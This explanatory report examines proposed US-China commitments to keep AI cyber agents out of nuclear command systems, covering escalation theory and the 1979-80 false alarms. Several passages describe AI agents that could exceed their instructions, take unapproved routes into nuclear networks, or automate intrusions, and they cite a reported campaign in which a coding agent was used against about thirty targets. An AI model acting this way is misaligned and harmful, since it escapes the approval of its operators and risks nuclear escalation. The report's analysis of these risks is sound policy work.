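# Commitments to keep AI cyber agents away from nuclear command, control and communications systems

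## Nuclear command systems, AI cyber agents and the proposed pledge

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that warns a state of attack and carries its leader's nuclear orders. Rival states have good reason to spy on each other's NC3 in peacetime and to disable it in a war, and hacking is one way to do either. Until recently people did the hacking, but AI systems can now carry out much of an intrusion on their own. Some specialists in the United States and China therefore want the two governments to promise to keep such systems out of each other's nuclear command networks, or at least to let only humans send them in.

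Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a recent version of the idea in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). About a week later, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed their proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

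The proposals respond to the fear that a government might find an AI agent in its warning or command network, interpret it as the start of a nuclear attack, and have only minutes to decide what to do. Whether that fear is reasonable depends first on how these networks work and how little time they leave for a decision.

### From a warning to an order

The American system serves as the example here because far more is public about it than about most others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sets out the official definitions. In US doctrine, nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the means of exercising it. The work divides into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, deciding,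 directing the forces, and keeping weapons and crews ready. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), puts the number of programmes across the network above 200.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the system through a hypothetical first strike. If a Russian missile left its silo, American infrared satellites would probably detect it first, from the heat of the rocket. Ground radars would then have to confirm the launch. US practice calls for independent kinds of sensor to agree, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the shortest flight paths, which run over the Arctic. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States closed south-facing radars in Texas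 and Georgia.

Meanwhile, officers join a series of secure conference calls, first to assess the sensor data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows. These calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre in the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide stays close to him with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries.

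The Pentagon command centre and Strategic Command turn that decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. They send it simultaneously by radio, satellite and very-low-frequency transmissions from aircraft trailing long wire antennas, which can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes before acting on it, and two people confirm each critical action.

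All of this has to happen while the missile is in the air, which takes about 25 minutes between Russia and the United States. Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes' warning for intercontinental attacks generally, and only minutes for a missile from a submarine or from a launcher in the same region. The president has only the time left after detection, the conference calls and the transmission of the order to think.

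Those figures describe the worst case. As Shanahan points out, leaders in other kinds of crisis might have days or weeks to deliberate. The minutes matter so much because some states keep the option of launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands. (Terms vary. Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and keeps "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.)

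One argument for the option to fire on warning is that missile silos do not move and the enemy knows where they are, so a leader who waits may lose the missiles in them, and perhaps also the command posts and radio links needed to order anything else. Fear of losing command posts and radio links led the United States to build backup command posts inside mountains and aboard aircraft. The option may also help to deter an attack, since an enemy cannot count on destroying the missiles in the ground. Submarines weaken the argument considerably. They are hard to find, so a state that has them can absorb a strike and retaliate later, although getting orders to them during a war is difficult. US plans contain elements of firing on warning, firing after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack, and the US government deliberately does not disclose which it would choose.

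A leader who fires early acts without certainty, because the only evidence at that point is sensor data, and nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch. Anything that casts doubt on the sensors or the links during those minutes is therefore far more dangerous in a state that might launch under attack than in one that has firmly decided to wait.

### Equipment with two jobs

Much of this equipment also serves conventional war, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. Hays gives the example of the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry protected military communications. The United States certifies them for nuclear orders, but most of their traffic is conventional. The command centre in the Pentagon directs both conventional and nuclear forces. The sensors that detect nuclear explosions around the world are mainly on GPS satellites, which both the armed forces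 and civilians use for navigation.

The overlap is not unique to the United States. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of a long-running US-China expert dialogue on AI, raises it in his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He lists shared satellite channels and missiles and bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and doubts that states could separate the two missions even if they tried. Shanahan adds that many networks outside NC3 feed into it or could connect to it, and that the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

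This complicates any promise to leave "NC3" alone. An attacker who wants to disrupt a rival's conventional forces has reason to attack a communications satellite, and may not know or much care that it also carries nuclear orders.

### What a cyber operation involves

Breaking into a nuclear command system is slow work, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the steps a state would have to take. The operation begins with long reconnaissance to learn what equipment the target uses and how it fits together. Engineers then tailor their code to that target, since almost every cyber operation needs custom work. The team tests and rehearses the operation, partly to satisfy commanders that it will work as intended. It also has to study the people who operate the system, because a crew that loses one communications link may switch to another.

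The intruders then get in, perhaps through a remote connection, a deceived employee or a component tampered with before delivery. Once inside, they try to stay hidden, often for a long time. They watch how their code behaves, send it updates and instructions, and look elsewhere for signs that the owner has noticed. They do any damage at the end, if at all. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, took years to prepare, and Lindsay expects the command system of a working nuclear force to be a harder target.

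Hays notes that many core American systems grew out of older analogue technology, which protects them from certain kinds of attack. The vulnerable points tend to be where old equipment connects to new digital components.

Intruders can use the same access for spying and for sabotage. Code that controls a computer in a satellite ground station can copy the data passing through, and the intruders can send it new instructions months after getting in to alter or block that data. Lindsay writes that hackers can turn an opponent's computers into "spies or saboteurs". The possible results he lists include a false alarm from forged data, a real attack that the sensors miss, and a launch order that fails.

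Knowledge gathered for intelligence, such as a map of the network, is also what an attacker would need to disable it. Lindsay therefore sees two motives for getting into NC3, intelligence in peacetime and counterforce in wartime. Counterforce means operations to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces or the means to command them. An owner who discovers an intruder's code cannot easily tell why it was put there.

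Lindsay thought these hurdles would screen out most would-be intruders. He expected attempts mainly from other nuclear powers, which have the intelligence services to carry out an intrusion and the weapons to protect themselves if it goes wrong. But he was writing in 2019 about operations run by teams of people. AI cyber agents can do much of that work, though they help less with getting the secret knowledge needed to break into a closed system.

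### Who approves what an AI cyber agent does

An AI cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of a computer intrusion with little or no human direction. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, writing in the *Cyber Defense Review*, note that "agent" has lately come to mean a system driven by a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that can act without direct human oversight. They also include partly autonomous systems, which makes the category broad. For a pledge about nuclear command, the useful question is exactly what a person has approved.

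Under the tightest arrangement, the agent must wait for a person to approve each step, such as scanning a network or moving to the next machine. This gives up much of the speed that makes agents attractive, but it gives the person a chance to notice that the next machine belongs to a missile-warning station, if they know how to recognise such a machine.

Under a looser arrangement, a person approves the mission and the agent works out the steps. A campaign made public in November 2025 largely worked this way. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets. According to Just Security, the group automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation.

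An agent might also act without anyone's approval. A state might design a system to do this, such as a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity. AsiaOne reports that Jiang worries the other side could read such a response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Sisson lists three ways it could happen against the state's wishes: an agent could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised by an outsider.

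Military writers describe the human role as "in the loop", where the machine waits for a person's decision, "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in, or "out of the loop". These labels match the arrangements above only roughly, and they can overstate how much control the person has. Sun cautions that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person does little more than sign off.

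Mission-level approval is difficult to apply to nuclear command because an agent could enter NC3 during an approved operation without anyone having approved that intrusion. For example, an officer might approve an operation against a rival's military communications, and the agent might find that the easiest route runs through a ground station that also relays nuclear orders. It could take that route without malfunctioning. Entanglement between nuclear and conventional systems makes it easy for this to happen unintentionally.

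### Three commitments, and a different promise

The proposals now in circulation reduce to three possible commitments, from the weakest to the broadest:

- **Human-authorisation rule:** only a person may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another state's NC3.
- **Exclusion pledge:** a state's AI cyber agents will not operate against another state's NC3.
- **Non-interference pledge:** a state will not conduct any cyber operation against another state's NC3, whether by people or by AI.

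Sisson's September 2026 proposal is a human-authorisation rule. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, suggested that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems, which is close to an exclusion pledge.

If an officer ordered an AI cyber agent to disable a rival's early-warning radar, the human-authorisation rule would allow it, because a person gave the order. The exclusion pledge would forbid it, though the officer could still assign the job to human hackers. The non-interference pledge would forbid the attack whether the agent or the hackers carried it out. An agent that attacked the radar without anyone's orders would breach all three commitments.

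These commitments differ from one that already exists. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a statement that *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) discusses alongside the AI talks of 2026. That promise covers each state's own launch decisions, whereas the commitments above cover what a state does to another state's systems, so a government could keep either promise while breaking the other. It could leave every launch decision to its president and still send agents into a rival's warning network, where forged data might mislead a leader who has full control over the launch decision. It could also stay out of foreign networks and automate a great deal at home. The United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning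 data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and an exclusion pledge would not affect that.

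## Why an intrusion can look like preparation for a first strike

All three commitments rest on the fear that a government will mistake an intrusion into its NC3 for the start of a nuclear attack, even if those behind it planned no such attack. Specialists call the result inadvertent escalation, which occurs when someone acts deliberately but neither expects nor intends the act to escalate the conflict.

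No nuclear war has started this way, so theorists rely mostly on deduction from what each side can see, what it fears and how long it has to decide.

### Acton's three mechanisms

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, laid out much of the reasoning in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). In a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia, each side would want to knock out the other's satellites, radars and communications links. Because of entanglement, some of that equipment also serves nuclear forces. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton calls attacks on this shared equipment "incidental attacks", because the attacker wants an advantage in the conventional war and damages the victim's nuclear command as a by-product.

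Crisis instability is the most familiar of his mechanisms. A state that fears losing most of its nuclear weapons in an enemy first strike has a reason to use them first, or at least get them ready. China and Russia have this fear about the United States. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of Russia's early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. The United States might attack those radars to protect its satellites, and Russian leaders might mistake this for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Russia could respond by dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or making nuclear threats, and any of these might convince US leaders that Russia was about to strike first. In an extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. Russian leaders would act on what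 they believed about the US ability to disarm Russia, even if they were wrong.

This problem is worse when a state relies on launch under attack, because it may see losing its warning sensors as much like losing its missiles. In 2019, Acton thought China was considering such a posture, at least for use during a crisis.

Misinterpreted warning differs in that the victim need not fear for its own arsenal. Acton's example is the United States, which is fairly confident that enough of its weapons would survive any attack. If China disabled American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional missile defences, it would also weaken the defence of the US homeland against a small nuclear attack, which relies on the same satellites. Officials in Washington might wrongly conclude that China had blinded the defences because it was about to launch nuclear missiles.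 Even a president certain of being able to retaliate would want to prevent that attack, and might threaten or even use nuclear weapons to do so.

The damage-limitation window concerns a later stage of the war. US strategy includes damage limitation, which means trying to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and intercept the rest. Finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors and communications. If an enemy were steadily destroying those systems, American leaders might worry that in another week they could no longer limit the damage from a nuclear attack, even if they didn't expect one soon. That would give them a reason to act early, for example by striking anti-satellite weapons deeper inside enemy territory than they had struck before.

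The usual remedy for crisis instability is an arsenal that can survive a first strike. Such an arsenal does not prevent a state from misinterpreting warnings of an attack, so the case for keeping intruders out of NC3 applies to strong nuclear powers as well as weak ones.

It is less clear how far real governments would reason this way. Acton and colleagues report that people in China and Russia generally do not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. The researchers think this increases the danger, because leaders who do not expect misunderstandings take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst about ambiguous events during a war. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because those leaders' thinking is mostly secret.

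### What hacking adds

Bombs and missiles could set off any of these mechanisms, but Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that cyber operations add several new ways for a state to reach the wrong conclusion.

A state might mistake spying for an attack, since the same access can be used for both. Working out what a piece of code can do takes time, possibly more than a crisis allows. Even if the state proved that the code only copies data, the intruder could still use the same weakness to attack until the state found and closed it. A state usually never learns whether camouflage has hidden its missiles from satellites, but if it finds foreign code in its command network, it knows that some of its defences have failed and may fear that an attack on its forces is close.

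Malware can also spread further than its developers intended. Hackers targeting a purely conventional military network might infect a nuclear one because of a design flaw or an incomplete map of the connections. Physically separating the networks reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and Acton sees these as possible points of contact between the two sets of networks. Military planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will miss and hit a neighboring building, but they have much less evidence for estimating where malware will spread, because they usually cannot test it on the real target without revealing it.

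The victim might also blame the wrong country for an intrusion. Attribution, or working out who carried out an operation and on whose orders, becomes more accurate with time. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American NC3. If US officials found malware there during a confrontation with one of them, they might feel they had to assume that country was responsible, much as they wrongly assumed in 1998 that Iraq was behind a hack by teenagers.

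A state could believe it was under cyberattack even when there was no intruder. A sophisticated cyberattack may leave no visible sign, so a network that looks clean is weak evidence of safety. Acton argues that a government could believe it was under attack simply because it knew its opponent was skilled. If an old component then failed, the operators might blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. A false belief about a hidden cyberattack can also last much longer than a false missile warning, which is dangerous but ends when no missile arrives.

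That belief can do harm before any crisis. Acton describes two precautions a worried state might take. It could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, for fear that hackers would use the locks against it. It could also give officers further down the chain of command advance authority to launch, in case they lost contact with their leaders. Both precautions would make it more likely that the state could retaliate, but would also increase the risk of a launch its leaders never wanted.

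Acton's argument easily extends to AI cyber agents, though he was not writing about them. In most of his cases, the person who approves the operation considers it fairly routine. An agent that picks its own route through a network adds another way for a routine operation to end up in NC3. It could also leave its owner unable to explain quickly what had happened.

### Intrusions that stay hidden

Acton is mainly concerned with intrusions that the victim discovers or imagines, while Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry more about intrusions that go undetected.

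Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear deterrence depends on letting the enemy see what one has, whereas a cyber weapon works only while it stays secret. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. It lost little, since knowing about a missile does not make it much easier to stop. When both sides can see roughly how a war would end, both have a strong reason to settle. But the owner of a cyber weapon cannot prove that it exists without showing the victim what to repair, a difficulty Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem.

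Suppose country A has secretly broken into country B's command network and believes it can block B's launch orders. In a later nuclear crisis, each tries to make the other back down by raising the risk of war. Both stand firm, because A thinks B can't carry out its threats and B thinks its deterrent works. A could clear up the misunderstanding by telling B what it has done, but B would then fix the network and A would lose its advantage. So both take bigger risks than they would if they agreed on whether B could launch.

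A's confidence could be misplaced too, because A has probably never been able to test its weapon on the real network. Acton doubts that a cyberattack could permanently shut down a nuclear command system. He thinks an attacker could at most hope for a "pause button" that delays the victim's response.

Gartzke and Lindsay are less sure what happens when B finds the intrusion. B might compromise, having learned that its position is weaker than it thought, or it might use its weapons while it still can. If B repairs the network, the balance of power returns to what it was, but B now knows something about A's intentions and the two may become more hostile. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the most dangerous pairs to be unequal ones, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger country has the skill to get in and more reason to try, because blocking a small arsenal might save it from a nuclear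 attack.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a victim would connect an intrusion with a first strike because disabling a command network achieves little on its own. The victim will eventually restore the network and will be expecting an attack when it does. Disabling it makes sense mainly as the first step in an attack on the weapons themselves. They see this logic in Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War programme to jam Soviet command links and send false orders over them just before a strike.

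Their theory leaves out domestic politics and the psychology of individual leaders, and they describe the effect as a slight increase in a very small risk. The theory also assumes that A knows it has an advantage. If A's AI cyber agent entered B's network without A's knowledge, A would have no reason to become bolder. The danger would then come from B finding the agent, through the mechanisms Acton describes.

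### Which parts of the network matter most

Acton, Gartzke and Lindsay mostly treat NC3 as a single target. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the danger depends on how a state has built its network. She distinguishes networks that run through a few large hubs from those that spread the work over many small nodes linked by several paths, and considers whether nuclear and conventional functions share equipment.

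A network with a few hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables one hub may cripple the whole system. If the network is also purely nuclear, the attacker knows what it is hitting. Schneider expects this design to create the greatest temptation to start a nuclear war deliberately, because a state might believe it could block retaliation. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy has reason to attack them in a conventional war, and she expects the risk of inadvertent escalation to be highest. A dense network of many small nodes shared with conventional forces is harder to cripple, but its complexity makes it difficult to understand, and she thinks accidental nuclear use is most likely there. The safest design, a dense and purely nuclear network, is also the most expensive and least efficient.

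This complicates the common recommendation to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones. Separation reduces the chance that somebody attacks NC3 by mistake, but in a network with only a few hubs, it also makes a deliberate attack more attractive.

Schneider applies the scheme to the parts of a nuclear force. Modern states have many sensors, so disabling one does little damage. The centres that combine their data are fewer and more valuable, and command posts are fewer still. She considers command posts the hardest cyber targets and the most dangerous, since losing them could mean losing control of the whole force.

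Schneider is most worried about attacks that corrupt data. An intruder might leave a warning centre running but insert false information or alter the data it receives. Software can often spot one faulty sensor by comparing it with the others, but it is harder to recover when the fault is in the centre that does the comparing. If the operators do not fully understand the software, even a small manipulation could make them distrust everything on their screens. She thinks this kind of attack is more likely than a successful attack on a command post, and also more likely to lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons, particularly if nuclear forces are already on alert.

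Schneider draws these hypotheses from network theory and has not tested them against cases. She argues that too much of the earlier literature rests on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond, but her own rankings are partly open to the same criticism. Her point about trust still matters for a pledge about AI cyber agents. An agent that only copied data could do some of the same harm once the system's owner found it, because the owner would have to wonder what else it had touched.

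### What the United States has threatened to do

The United States has said publicly that it might answer a non-nuclear attack on its NC3 with nuclear weapons. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it would consider nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities" (quoted in Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo, *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, War on the Rocks, 2022). The passage does not mention hacking, but a serious enough cyberattack would fit its description.

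In 2022 the Biden administration said more vaguely that nuclear weapons also served to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (quoted in TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*). The phrase does not name command systems, though an attack that crippled them would be an obvious candidate. The administration also considered and rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

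There has been no formal review since then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators in March 2026 that the administration would not conduct one. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that he called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The Pentagon is reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will not publish the result.

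The US position in 2026 is therefore not entirely clear. The latest formal text, from 2022, is vague, but the official in charge of policy has praised the explicit 2018 text. Both leave room for a nuclear response to a crippling attack on NC3, and a cautious foreign planner would assume that the 2018 threat still stands. Russia made a similar threat in 2020, when it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an attack disrupted critical sites in a way that would undermine its nuclear response.

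Such threats may discourage deliberate attacks. Acton describes the 2018 version as an attempt to warn adversaries about the risks of attacking dual-use systems, but he calls the threat disproportionate and says they might dismiss it as bluster. He suggests that less aggressive language could be more helpful. Another difficulty is that the threat concerns attacks, and a government that has just found foreign code in its warning network may not know whether it is facing an attack or spying.

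The employment review could affect the damage-limitation window. NBC News reported in August that the Pentagon would put less emphasis on damage limitation, and Colby came close to accepting that the United States and China can each devastate the other. If Washington stopped planning to limit damage in a nuclear war, it would have less reason to panic about losing the sensors needed to do so, and China and Russia would have less reason to fear a disarming strike. But Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at Carnegie, told Breaking Defense that he expects the United States to keep damage-limitation capabilities against each country. He thinks it is only postponing the question of how to deal with both at once.

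### How much an intrusion should change a leader's mind

In these arguments, an intrusion counts as evidence of a coming strike. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, can show how strong that evidence is. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that in a serious crisis there is a 1% chance that the other side is preparing a nuclear strike. If it is, the victim will see an intrusion in its NC3 80% of the time. If it is not, the victim will still see one 20% of the time, because states spy on each other, code spreads and third parties interfere. The chance of a strike after an intrusion is then:

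(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 0.008 ÷ 0.206 ≈ 4%

The risk has roughly quadrupled, but the innocent explanation is still far more likely. If a pledge cuts the 20% to 2%, the 80% stays the same, because a state planning a nuclear war is unlikely to worry about breaking a promise on hacking. The same calculation then puts the risk at 0.008 ÷ 0.0278, or about 29%.

| In 10,000 crises | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
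|---|---|---|
| Intrusion seen, strike coming | 80 | 80 |
| Intrusion seen, no strike coming | 1,980 | 198 |
| Chance of a strike after an intrusion | about 4% | about 29% |
| Chance of a strike if no intrusion appears | 0.25% | 0.21% |

The pledge removes nine out of ten misleading signals, but each one that remains is much more alarming because a leader has much less reason than before to put an intrusion down to ordinary spying.

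The pledge could make a government safer if its leader acts on a small chance of attack, but more dangerous if its leader waits for stronger evidence. One leader might take a dangerous step, such as preparing missiles for launch, once the chance of a strike passed 3%. That leader would react wrongly in 1,980 of the 10,000 crises without the pledge and in 198 with it. A leader who waited for 10% would never act on an intrusion alone without the pledge, but with it would act on every intrusion and be wrong 198 times.

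So a pledge needs a way to handle the intrusions that still happen. To return the estimate from 29% to 4%, the victim would need further evidence ten times as likely to appear if no strike was coming as if one was. A denial alone would not be enough, because an attacker would deny it too. Clear readings from independent missile-warning sensors might be enough, if the victim still trusted them.

The effect is smaller if the pledge covers only AI cyber agents. Suppose people carry out half of the innocent intrusions and continue at the same rate, while the pledge prevents nine tenths of those by AI agents. The 20% then falls to 11%, and an intrusion raises the estimate to about 7%. This pledge prevents fewer false signals than a broader one would, but those that remain are less alarming than they would be under the broader pledge. This assumes that the victim cannot tell whether a person or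 an AI agent was responsible.

The danger also depends heavily on how likely a strike seemed before the intrusion. In ordinary peacetime the chance of an imminent strike is much lower than 1%. If it were 0.01%, an intrusion would raise it to about 0.04% without the pledge and 0.4% with it, and neither figure would give a sensible leader reason to prepare for war. The pledge makes intrusions rarer but more alarming, which is a problem mainly in a crisis.

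### The case that cyber operations seldom escalate

Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo think much of this concern may be misplaced. Like Lindsay, they stress how hard it is to get into a nuclear command system and stay hidden there, and the results may still disappoint the attacker. States also prefer to keep such operations secret. An intrusion could cause escalation only if the victim found it during a crisis, which Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo consider fairly unlikely. Even then, they expect a limited reaction, because cyber operations rarely destroy anything and their effects are usually temporary. Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, for instance, disrupted service for only a few hours. They regard cyber operations as less escalatory than a direct attack on nuclear forces or the use of anti-satellite weapons.

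Schneider summarises studies of large numbers of cyber incidents, of hacking during conventional wars, and of how people respond in war games and surveys. These studies find little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent, and the operations sometimes seem to calm crises. Researchers have suggested that this is because the physical effects are small, people react less emotionally to hacking than to bombing, and countries depend on many of the same civilian networks. Cyber operations may also let a government respond to a provocation without using force. Gartzke and Lindsay broadly accept this view of cyber conflict but treat attacks on NC3 as a rare exception.

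That exception is reasonable because little of the reassuring research concerns attacks on a nuclear command system during a confrontation between nuclear powers. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge that findings about cyber operations calming a crisis do not extend well to nuclear crises, where clarity matters more. They are particularly worried about a government deliberately revealing a cyber operation to its opponent as a signal. Even if Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, they think it might disperse its forces or give commanders advance authority to launch, which could lead to an accident.

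Time pressure also changes what counts as a limited effect. A few hours without power is a nuisance for a city, but a few hours without a warning system is much longer than a missile takes to reach its target. A leader considering launch under attack has minutes to decide what to do, while ordinary victims of hacking can first spend weeks working out who attacked them.

Entanglement also weakens the argument that intrusions with small effects pose little risk. An intrusion that damages nothing can still cause misinterpreted warning, which depends on what the victim thinks will happen next. And if nuclear and conventional forces share a network, hackers may enter NC3 during an operation that nobody thought sensitive enough to need special care.

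The argument from secrecy is stronger for a single, carefully managed operation than for many. Even if each intrusion is unlikely to be discovered, the chance that at least one will be grows with their number. AI cyber agents could make intrusions cheap enough for states to run many more. An agent that entered NC3 by accident also would not have planned to hide there.

The comparison with physical attacks is harder to answer. Destroying an early-warning satellite is more visible than hacking it, harder to reverse and probably more frightening. Acton's mechanisms apply at least as strongly to physical attacks, which might come within days of the start of a war between major powers. None of the three commitments about cyber operations would prevent such attacks.

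## What false alarms and past cyber operations show

There is no public record of a nuclear power finding a rival's hackers inside its NC3 during a crisis. The nearest evidence comes from false alarms, when warning crews saw an attack that was not happening, and from cyber operations and drone strikes against related targets. None of these led to nuclear use, but the reasons vary a good deal.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

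At that time most American warning data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: one in the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Those posts also received some satellite and radar data directly, which they could use to check NORAD's results.

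The US missile warning system often produced odd readings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conference calls among duty officers in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Another 147 calls dealt with possible threats to North America. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, only four times. They had never convened the final level of conference, which includes the president.

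*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists what set off the four alarms. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch seemed to be on a course that might reach the United States. The other two were the famous alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

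On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

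In a memo that accompanies William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, which led them to judge the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes before NORAD declared that no attack was under way. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, while Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Both could be true if the crews got a warning but no orders.

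Investigators never worked out what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty did not need to know the cause, because they only had to establish that no missiles were flying. Clear radar screens would help less after an intrusion, because officers could not use them to determine what the foreign code was for.

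A faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending dummy attack messages, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and staff at the Maryland post saw 9,000, but nobody acted on the alarm.

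Early on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In under two minutes the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed 200 missiles and, soon after, 220 that had supposedly already landed. The duty officer there called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter.

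Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a less favorable account of the response. He asks why officers who knew the data were wrong took half an hour to end the alarm, and why they escalated to a higher conference before doing so. The senators said the duty officer used the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks the officers were following checklists that did not cover a display they didn't trust.

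The events of 6 June support him. NORAD had restored the same computer configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missile readings returned. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD rejected the data within minutes, but Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first reading.

NORAD's own screen had shown nothing wrong on either day, because the screen's data took a different route. NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Afterwards it installed a display to show those outgoing messages and stopped testing the lines with dummy attack messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

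These alarms ended safely largely because the fault affected only one path. An intruder who could alter both NORAD's messages and the direct sensor data would have removed the officers' best reason to doubt the warning. A competent forger would also have invented a more plausible attack. The senators worried instead that stray data introduced into the system might keep staff too busy to recognise a real attack. Brown, too, worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Podvig points out that training officers to expect such tricks could also distort their judgement.

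He also imagines an AI system producing the same alarm. A call to NORAD might not establish whether the alarm was real if NORAD's staff did not understand how the system had reached its assessment.

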